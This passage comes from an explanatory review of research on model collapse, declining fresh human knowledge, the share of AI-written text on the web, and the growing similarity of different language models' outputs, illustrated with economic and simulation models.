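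The separate lineages are no more accurate on average. About seven of the ten would still output "Francis", so a majority vote would usually be wrong. Their variety helps when someone checks the answers against the Vatican's announcement, because the correct answer is more likely to be among them.

Le observes that every effective remedy for collapse brings in information from outside the loop, and the experiments with several models fit that pattern. The models in Vu and colleagues' experiment had private human data to share. Hodel and West's models started with pretrained weights and wrote continuations of human-written passages in every round. Even so, the range of perplexities each group assigned to human text narrowed between the first round and the last, including in the group of 16.

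Pooling outputs can't supply a fact that no model's data contain. If all the models trained on text from before Leo became pope, their shared output would give no evidence that he had, however many models took part. Pooling might still lead to new conclusions by combining separate facts. If one model's data include the fact that a company has moved to Oslo, and another's include the fact that its director always lives near the head office, a model that learns both can infer where the director lives now. That inference would be new to the whole population, but it would be wrong if the company had since moved again.

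## Whether people keep supplying new knowledge

Models in a lineage can learn a new pope's name only if somebody learns it from the Vatican and publishes it. Most of the experiments described so far fixed the supply of such fresh text in advance, for example at 30% of each generation's training data. In practice, the supply depends on whether people choose to find things out and write them down, and a chatbot gives them an easier way to get answers. A useful model could therefore reduce the supply of fresh text that its successors need.

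### A chatbot in Rogers' population

In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, also published in a journal in 2026, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky simulated 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour changes about once in 100 steps. People who behave correctly have a 93% chance of surviving each step, compared with 85% for the rest. People who try to learn the best behaviour for themselves succeed 66% of the time, but the simulation lowers that rate by 5%, to 62.7%, as a penalty. Asking another person or the AI carries no penalty. After every step, the simulation sets the AI's knowledge to the population's average, so if 58% of people are right, someone who asks the AI has a 58% chance of a right answer.

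Collins and colleagues calculate that without any copying, the long-run share of people who are right is 0.627 × 0.93, or about 0.58. The share stayed at about 0.58 when they added the AI, even when copying from other people carried a larger penalty than asking the AI or was less reliable.

They then made the AI unavailable whenever asking it was less likely to succeed than finding out for oneself. People relied on the AI much less, but the share who were right did not change. People could still copy whenever copying worked better, which probably explains why the advantage disappeared again. The result may also depend on how people choose between ways of learning. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* that steering simulated agents toward the most promising ways of learning resolves a variant of the paradox.

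Letting people override the AI did help. They asked it first and, if its answer failed, tried to work out a better one themselves, as critical learners do. If everyone does this, the formula Collins and colleagues use implies a long-run share of about 0.89 when the world changes once in 100 steps, and 0.71 when it changes every other step. In their simulations, too, the gain was smaller when the world changed faster. However, the simulated people can tell without any effort whether an answer worked, which is a generous assumption for questions about medicine or law.

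When people overrode the AI's bad answers, updating it beyond a certain frequency barely improved what they knew, so a developer could save money by skipping some updates. Long gaps between updates did harm, especially when the world changed quickly.

The AI could also gather new knowledge itself, for instance by running code or taking measurements. When this took few resources and usually worked, the population knew much more, whether or not people overrode the AI. When it took few resources but often failed, the AI kept reaching wrong conclusions and passing them on, and the population ended up knowing less unless people were already overriding bad answers.

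Collins and colleagues also simulated a loss of skill. Each time someone learned from the AI, their chance of finding something out alone fell by a tenth, so seven uses more than halved it. When critical learners could ask only the AI, a population that lost skill this way did worse than one whose skills stayed intact. When people could also learn from each other, which carried a larger penalty but didn't reduce their skill, they gradually abandoned the AI and the population stayed well informed. The simulation may exaggerate the damage because it doesn't let people regain lost skill through practice.

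### When people's writing trains the next model

The AI in those simulations learns from people and never from another model's text. Le adds that step. A share h of people find out what they need, at cost c, and are always right. Everyone else asks the current model. All of them write down what they believe, and models directly write a share s of the next training corpus, so the fresh fraction is f = (1 − s)h. The next model's accuracy when people use it is

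aₜ₊₁ = (1 − u)[f + (1 − f)σaₜ]

This resembles the earlier equation for outdated facts, except that even fresh text can go out of date before people ask the new model.

Someone who asks the model earns a on average, and someone who finds out earns 1 − c. As in Rogers' population, people drift toward whichever pays more until the two payoffs are equal. Accuracy therefore settles at

a* = 1 − c

Putting 1 − c into the accuracy equation for both generations gives the fresh fraction that keeps accuracy at that level:

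f* = (1 − c)(1 − (1 − u)σ) / ((1 − u)(1 − (1 − c)σ))

The share of people who find out is f*/(1 − s). With c = 0.3 and u = 0.05, as in the earlier examples, it rises quickly as models write more of the text:

| Text written by models (s) | People who find out, perfect copying | People who find out, copying fidelity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 29% |
| 30% | 18% | 41% |
| 60% | 31% | 72% |
| 80% | 61% | – |

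The model is right 70% of the time in every case that shows a percentage. Extra model-written text makes the model less accurate at first, so some of its users do better to find the answer themselves, and their writing brings accuracy back to 70%. The dash marks a case where the model would be right less than 70% of the time even if everyone found the answer themselves and published it, so nobody has a reason to ask the model.

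The average payoff is 0.70 throughout, the same as without a model. In Le's simulation of 4,000 people and 4,000 facts, the payoff rose when the model arrived, while many people were still finding things out, and then fell back to 0.70. Some people must keep finding things out even if the facts never change. With u = 0 and a copying fidelity of 0.9, these people make up 19% of the population when models write none of the text directly.

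The model's long-run accuracy here depends on how much of the value of being right is used up by finding out the answer. If finding out uses up a tenth of that value, the model settles at 90% accuracy, and if it uses up 60%, the model settles at 40%. Better training methods don't raise this accuracy, just as better copying didn't raise the average payoff in Rogers' population. By this reasoning, a chatbot will be least reliable on the questions that people find hardest to check.

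Le assumes that a model gives each answer as often as it appears in the training text. Some models instead favour the most common answer, so they state a new fact only once it appears in most of the relevant text. When Le simulated this with nine statements about each fact, the fresh fraction needed for accuracy to settle at 70% rose from 12% to 32%.

### People with different costs, and people who check

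A reporter in St Peter's Square can learn the new pope's name far more easily than someone in another country. Le therefore also let the cost of finding out vary evenly across people from 0 to 0.6, with the same average of 0.3. When models write 30% of the text, people whose cost is below 0.19 find out for themselves and the rest ask the model. The model is right 81% of the time, and the average payoff is 0.84 instead of 0.70.

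The gains go to people for whom finding things out is hard. Someone with a cost of 0.6 earns 0.40 without the model and 0.81 with it, while someone with a cost of 0.1 earns 0.90 either way. Unequal costs are much more realistic than equal ones, so the claim that a chatbot leaves nobody better off should not be taken literally. Accuracy still depends on people who find things out, and it falls from 84% when models write none of the text to 76% when they write 60%.

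Checking the model's answers raises the average payoff even when everyone has the same costs. If a check costs 0.05, the average payoff is 0.929, the same as in the earlier example of critical learners with free riders, because the model's users face the same choice. The outcome is also stable. When more people check, the model becomes more accurate, so skipping the check becomes more attractive. The reverse happens when fewer people check.

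Reaching that payoff takes a lot of checking, though. By Le's equations, 68% of people check if models write none of the training text directly, and about 98% do if models write 30% of it. At 60%, everyone checks and the average payoff falls to 0.915. Le's model also assumes that everyone who checks then publishes the right answer. But a person who checks the rules on asylum support before filling in a form benefits from the check without leaving anything for the next model to learn from. Le has not tested these predictions on real users.

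### How people could end up worse off

In Le's model, someone who finds out earns 0.70 whatever everyone else does, which keeps the average from settling below its level without AI. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) remove that guarantee by having people work in pairs. Each partner can do the work, give it to an AI or do nothing, and both partners benefit equally from what the pair produces. AI work starts out as good as human work but gets worse as more people use AI, because later models train on AI output.

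In one of their examples, two partners each do work that benefits both of them by 2.25 and takes the worker effort valued at 2. Without AI, everyone works and gets a net benefit of 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5. Using AI reduces the effort to 1.5, but once half the population uses it, AI work benefits each partner by only 1.75. An AI user then saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 in quality, so has no reason to stop. The user's partner also loses 0.5 but saves no effort in return. The average net benefit falls to 2.25, 10% less than without AI.

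Baumann and colleagues prove that such a loss occurs whenever three conditions hold: AI gets worse with use, the work is worth doing without AI, and the population settles on a mixture of human and AI work. AI still makes people better off on tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing meetings. But people who get used to AI for routine work may also use it for writing or research, where the model predicts a loss.

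They conclude that, without intervention, individually sensible use of AI will "assuredly" reduce collective welfare. That is too strong, because it assumes that AI work is never better than human work. OpenAI's computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which no human researcher had proved, is a counterexample. The conclusion also assumes that AI quality falls substantially with use, although the experiments on accumulated data suggest that developers can limit that fall. Everyone in their game also has the same costs, so a mixture of human and AI work can't arise just because some people find the work easier than others.

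*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) warns of a different danger, which comes from AI being too accurate. The paper separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a case learns about both. The patient benefits mainly from the knowledge of the case, while the addition to general knowledge helps everyone else, and the doctor isn't rewarded for it. When AI gives good advice about individual cases, people therefore put less effort into studying them, and so do less to maintain general knowledge.

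General knowledge needs maintenance because the world keeps changing. If X is its precision, meaning one divided by the variance of the community's error, then

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + N) + Σ²

where N is what people's efforts add and Σ² is the variance that change introduces. With Σ² = 0.1 and N = 5, X stays at 5. If AI advice halves N, X falls toward 3.9. In the full model, the decline then feeds on itself, because knowing a patient's symptoms is less useful to a doctor who understands less about disease. Doctors put in still less effort, and X falls further.

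How far general knowledge falls depends on how strongly people respond to a lower return to learning. If a 1% drop in the return makes them cut their effort by less than 4%, general knowledge settles at a lower but positive level. If they cut it by more than 4%, general knowledge can disappear once it drops below some threshold. Beyond a certain level of AI accuracy, it disappears whatever its starting level. Under fairly mild conditions, people's welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then declines. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether the response of doctors or programmers is above or below 4%. Professional requirements, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, should make effort less sensitive to AI.

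They suggest that regulators could deliberately make AI advice less accurate. If general knowledge were already low, regulators would block the advice until that knowledge recovered, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. This would give today's patients worse advice for the sake of later ones, which is hard to justify without evidence that general knowledge is declining.

The most questionable assumption is that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without general knowledge. A patient who takes the right drug gets better without understanding how it works, because the prescription contains the general knowledge. Another assumption of the basic model is that AI contributes no general knowledge of its own.

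Le's model differs from that of Acemoglu and colleagues mainly in what happens as people stop finding things out. In Le's model, the AI becomes less accurate, which gives its users a reason to start finding things out again, and the supply of new knowledge recovers. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, AI advice about individual cases stays accurate while general knowledge declines, so people have no such reason to return. A chatbot's advice on a contract, for example, might get worse as lawyers publish less about recent rulings, or it might stay good enough that few clients notice what is missing.

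*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) studies the variety of what people know. It represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve with fairly thick tails. Each of 25 people can pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from its middle, or do neither. The AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over 40% of the curve. Public knowledge is an estimate based on the latest 100 samples.

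Peterson measures how far public knowledge is from the truth on a scale where 0 means the two curves match and 1 means they don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. The distance with the 50% discount is more than four times the distance with no discount, although the paper gives the ratio as 3.2.

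People in this simulation earn more when their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth, so neglected knowledge becomes valuable. People who were quick to notice this bought more full samples, which limited the damage. Much of the harm came from turnover between generations, because each new generation assumed that the knowledge it inherited was complete. Without turnover, the tails were still thinner but did not keep shrinking. The effect was minimal when the AI left out only knowledge more than two standard deviations from the average. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much current models leave out, and Peterson assumed this amount and did not measure it.

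### Question sites, Wikipedia and checking

Data from websites where people share knowledge give some support to the concern. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell after ChatGPT appeared. The evidence strongly suggests that people were asking AI tools instead. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in the areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

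These studies show that people respond when an easier source of answers becomes available, which is an assumption in all the models. They are weaker evidence that new knowledge is disappearing, because counting posts doesn't show which kinds of posts have been lost. Many questions on such a site have answers elsewhere, and if those are the ones people have stopped posting, the next AI model loses little. The loss is greater when a programmer finds the cause of a new fault with a chatbot's help and never writes it up, because an answer on Stack Overflow would have been available to every programmer and every AI developer's crawler.

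The material people do publish may also contain less fresh information than it used to. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), an economic model of how AI use affects training data, cites research by Brooks and colleagues that found a growing amount of AI-generated text on Wikipedia, often of lower quality. In Le's terms, the fresh fraction is the product of h and 1 − s, and both may be falling.

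Research on how people judge AI answers gives little reason to expect them to check those answers as much as Le's stable outcome requires. Collins and colleagues cite studies in which people misjudged what AI systems can do or accepted wrong answers as correct. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists often misinterpreted AI recommendations. In an experiment by Bhatt and colleagues, users chose poorly when deciding which assistant should help with a question, and did better when software chose for them.

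These findings concern people's judgment and don't show how often people open a source in everyday use. They suggest that many users won't know when a check is needed. Software that shows the relevant passage beside each answer would help, because it makes checking easier and doesn't rely on users to suspect a mistake.

Some evidence also supports the loss of skill that Collins and colleagues simulated. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT remembered their own arguments less accurately. But forgetting an essay is very different from losing the ability to investigate something, and the study gives no basis for the simulation's 10% loss per use.

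### If AI makes finding out cheaper

The strongest reason for optimism is that AI makes finding out easier, as well as copying. It can search an archive, run a program's tests, explain a difficult paper, and produce proofs that a computer then checks. In Rogers' population, making it easier to find out was the only change that raised the average payoff, and the same is true in Le's model with equal costs and no checking. If AI cuts the cost of finding out, c, from 0.3 to 0.2, the AI model's accuracy and the average payoff both rise from 0.70 to 0.80. When models write 30% of the text, the same cut raises the share of people who find out from 18% to 30%.

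Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that creates new general knowledge without human effort, as it can in games or formal proofs. In that case, general knowledge never disappears completely, but more accurate AI advice still reduces human effort and lowers the level at which knowledge settles. AI that helps people pool what they know also makes collapse less likely, but in their model it prevents the decline only if pooling improves fast enough as the advice becomes more accurate.

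*Generative AI and Data Quality* shows that the effect of cheaper AI depends on the quality of the data AI produces. If AI produces better data than people do, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself, a small fall in AI's price can lead everyone to adopt it, and its output then further improves later AI. The paper estimates that new data from generative AI are only 8% as informative as human data. In that case, a fall in price leads every producer to use AI at first, but use drops to about 70% as the data get worse. The 8% estimate comes from experiments published by mid-2024 in which models trained on AI output, so it is weak evidence about current systems that test their results.

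The benefits of easier discovery will also be uneven, because AI has reduced the work of proving a theorem far more than the work of running a clinical trial. AI mostly makes it easier to copy facts that come from observation, and people still have to make the observations.

People could be paid to find things out and publish what they learn. Suppose that in Le's example with equal costs, everyone contributes to a fund that gives an extra 0.1 to each person who does this. People then keep asking the model only if it is right 80% of the time, so its accuracy rises to that level. When models write 30% of the text, the average payoff after contributions is 0.77, compared with 0.70 without the fund. The payment works because it rewards people for the benefit their findings bring to others.

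AI developers have a reason to pay for new text, but each can also train on public text that a rival has paid for. In the model in *Generative AI and Data Quality*, a monopolist would take its effect on future data into account when setting prices, but competing firms would not. The paper therefore recommends a tax on AI use in a competitive market. It recommends a subsidy under a monopoly, where high prices already restrict AI use too much.

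Any such payment also has to go to the people who supply new knowledge. In the earlier example of ten people who wrote about the pope, a fund that paid by the page would give nine tenths of its money to those who had copied "Francis" from a chatbot.

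## Signs of collapse and sameness in deployed models

Researchers outside the AI companies can measure how much AI text the web contains and compare commercial models' answers, but they cannot see how much of those models' training data came from other models.

### How much of the web models now write

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to train models. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

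Three other studies cover only English. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, also used Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published sites from the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles and list posts.

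| Source | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, first half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

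AI text makes up a larger share of new pages than of the whole web, which still includes many pages older than ChatGPT. Graphite found that the AI-generated share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. This is compatible with AI text growing faster across the whole web, because a steady half of new articles adds more AI text each year than the smaller share did while it was rising.

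The two figures for all English pages are harder to reconcile. Both teams used Open Pangram, a classifier that learned from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Such a detector misses some AI pages and flags some human ones, so researchers have to correct the raw count:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction and added a second detector for English. They measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. It detected about 72% of known AI-written text in English but only 36% in other languages.

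Bestvater and colleagues reported the raw share. Their false alarm rate was about 1%, so they probably set a stricter threshold. Correcting their 10% for that rate and a detection rate of 72% would raise it to about 13%. The corrected share would reach 33% only if the detector caught just 28% of AI pages. The teams may also have treated light editing differently, but the gap is unexplained, so the AI share of English pages remains uncertain by a factor of about three.

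Both teams agree that AI text is much more common on .com sites than on government or university sites. Visokay and colleagues put it at 29.5% of .com pages and about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. The least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses, accounted for 79% of the growth. The share was 11.6% in the most central group, a few hundred domains such as Wikimedia's. A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore collect less AI text than a random crawl would.

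None of these figures measures the fresh fraction, f. People retell chatbots' answers in their own words, and a detector may miss that text even though it isn't fresh data. A detector may also flag fresh data, such as a council employee's announcement of a new bus timetable written with a chatbot's help.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages on the web were 33% more alike in meaning than other pages, and more cheerful. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more factual errors or more uniform writing styles, but this comparison of months covers only 33 of them, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

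### What developers disclose about synthetic data

Developers used to list their training data, but some now disclose little about it. Vu and colleagues compared the published reports on successive Llama, GPT and Phi models. Meta named Common Crawl, Wikipedia and other sources for the first Llama, but referred only to "a variety of data sources" for the third. OpenAI gave no details for GPT-4. Microsoft has been more open about its Phi models. It trained the early ones partly on synthetic "textbooks", and synthetic data made up 40% of the pretraining mixture for Phi-4, according to its 2024 technical report. The older reports also show that developers reused old datasets and added new ones, which is much closer to accumulation than to replacement.

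In controlled experiments on which synthetic data help, Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. With large training sets, a mixture of one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as web text alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on web text alone. Training on synthetic textbooks alone gave clearly worse results on many kinds of text, especially with small training sets.

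A likely reason is that a rephrased page keeps the facts its human author supplied, while a textbook that a model writes from scratch contains only what the model learned in training. These were single rounds of training, so they don't show what happens when models rephrase pages that earlier models have already rephrased.

### Better models on a web with more AI text

Frontier models have not undergone a fast, general collapse from training on AI text. The models of 2026 are far better than those of 2023. OpenAI's results on 372 open mathematical problems and the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis both date from the last months of 2026. Models as degraded as the later generations in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, which continued a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits, could not have produced them.

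Deployed models could still be losing rare knowledge. Developers filter web text before training, and they can keep using old archives. Of the 71 Common Crawl snapshots in Visokay and colleagues' study, 30 date from before 2022. Those snapshots preserve rare facts that haven't changed, but they contain nothing about later events, such as the election of Pope Leo XIV. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming may also come from reinforcement learning, which gets its information from verifiers, so a model can get better at proofs while forgetting the history of small towns.

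Benchmark scores can hide that loss, just as average error can. If 5% of a test's questions concern obscure subjects, and accuracy falls from 40% to 20% on those but rises from 60% to 90% on the rest between one model and the next, the overall score still rises from 59% to 86.5%. A rising score also doesn't show how much better the model would have been without AI text in its training data. The plateau that Dohmatob and colleagues predicted would at first look like slightly slower progress.

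### Different companies' models, similar answers

Sameness is easier to study because anyone can question the models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, sampled 50 answers per request from each model, and measured how similar the answers were using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Identical texts have a similarity score of 1.

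In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested 15 newer models on metaphors and found nearly the same similarity within models, 0.805. But they dispute what it means, because two answers to the same request share a topic and format and so score highly even when their ideas differ. For example, one answer might describe time as a river and another as a thief. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs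 exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Counting ideas avoids this problem. A river appeared in 90% of the metaphors for time from 43 of the original study's models, and in about 80% of those from the newer models. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Only a human baseline could show whether models overuse the image. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

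*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) includes a human baseline, though for simpler tasks. Wenger and Kenett gave 22 models and 102 people standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. Individually, the models matched or outperformed the people, but their answers resembled each other much more than the people's did. This remained true when they kept only one model per family.

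The same problem affects requests for research ideas. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 12 models from four companies generated similar hypotheses after reading the same paper. A laboratory that uses models from all four companies may therefore explore few more ideas than a laboratory that prompts a single model repeatedly.

Whether models are becoming more alike depends on what researchers measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) and *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) both found that newer models from different families are closer together in meaning. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, including wording, layout and grammar. They used a scale on which 1 means that two models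 differ no more than two answers from the same model do, and 0 means that they differ as much as randomly paired answers:

| Measure | Similarity between models |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning | 0.91 |
| Matching sentences | 0.81 |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.34 |
| Use of headers | 0.24 |
| Opening phrases | 0.12 |

Between 2024 and 2026, individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Different models moved further apart on 14 of 21. They moved closer together in overall meaning, which agrees with the other two studies. Their outputs increasingly contain similar ideas, but each model has its own style. This doesn't show that the models learned the ideas from each other, because shared web data and similar tuning would have the same effect.

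### Whether people converge too

Several experiments found that people's work becomes more alike when they use a chatbot. Wenger and Kenett describe one by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which writers with help from GPT-4 wrote stories that were more creative but also more similar to each other. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) analysed ideas for a toy made from a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of those from people who worked without it. Nine of the ChatGPT users gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

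Padmakumar and He (2024) found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a preference-tuned model, but not when they wrote with an untuned one. They traced the similarity to the text the model wrote, because the parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

In an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), more than 800 people suggested ideas after seeing a mixture of earlier participants' ideas and AI ideas. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced a wider range of ideas, although individual ideas were no more creative. The range may have widened because the AI ideas added to other people's suggestions instead of replacing them.

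People's speech may be changing as well. Yakura and colleagues (2024) analysed about 280,000 videos from academic YouTube channels. In the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers used some of the words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "meticulous" and "delve", up to 51% more than in the three years before. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot had written or edited. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent on web pages since 2023, but part of that rise comes from pages written by AI. Even if people are picking up words from chatbots, that is much weaker evidence of convergence than if they were picking up ideas.

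### Why smaller languages may be at greater risk

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that collapse would first harm communities with little text online. Drift supports part of this argument. A word that occurs once in ten million words appears about 100 times in a billion-word corpus and about once in a ten-million-word corpus. One round of copying will almost certainly preserve the word in the larger corpus, but has a 37% chance of losing it in the smaller one. It also takes less AI text to swamp a small corpus, and speakers of the language often can't afford to collect more human text.

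In a theoretical example, Jarvis and colleagues calculate that cutting a model's error tenfold takes ten times as much data if people wrote all of it, but a hundred times as much if a tenth of it is synthetic.

So far, researchers have measured exposure to AI text better than harm from it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 17% of pages without any English, about half the rate for English pages. But this figure pools all other languages, so it is a poor guide to the rate in any small language. Over half of these pages were in languages the team had no examples of when it set the detector's threshold. Filters that rely on such detectors could remove human writing in these languages and leave AI text in place.

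The problem also predates chatbots. Brian Thompson and colleagues (2024) found that a large fraction of web text in less common languages was probably machine-translated. Models trained on that text could learn translation errors as ordinary usage.

### How to tell collapse from tuning

Xie and Hu list several warning signs of collapse, including falling entropy, fewer distinct word sequences and early losses on rare names. Preference tuning also lowers entropy and makes answers more repetitive, so those signs cannot identify the cause in a finished chatbot. Other observations could:

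| Observation | If AI text is causing collapse | If tuning is causing the narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Successive base models, before tuning | Newer ones predict rare human text worse | No such decline |
| Rare facts that have not changed | Missing however one asks | Often return with a different prompt |
| Retraining without AI pages | Rare knowledge returns | Little changes |
| Differences between subjects | Largest losses where AI text is most common | Losses follow the tuning examples and rewards |

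No single row is decisive. A newer base model might do worse on a subject because its developer removed useful pages, and base models can pick up a chatbot's habits from web text, as Fortier and colleagues suspect. The test must also use facts that haven't changed, or outdated answers would look like collapse.

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a base model on equal amounts of recent web text, one with suspected AI pages and one without, and compare them on obscure facts and on human writing from before 2022. Researchers would also need a third copy trained on pages known to be written by people, because a detector used to remove AI pages also discards some human writing. They could already do this on a small scale with open models such as OLMo, whose training data are public.
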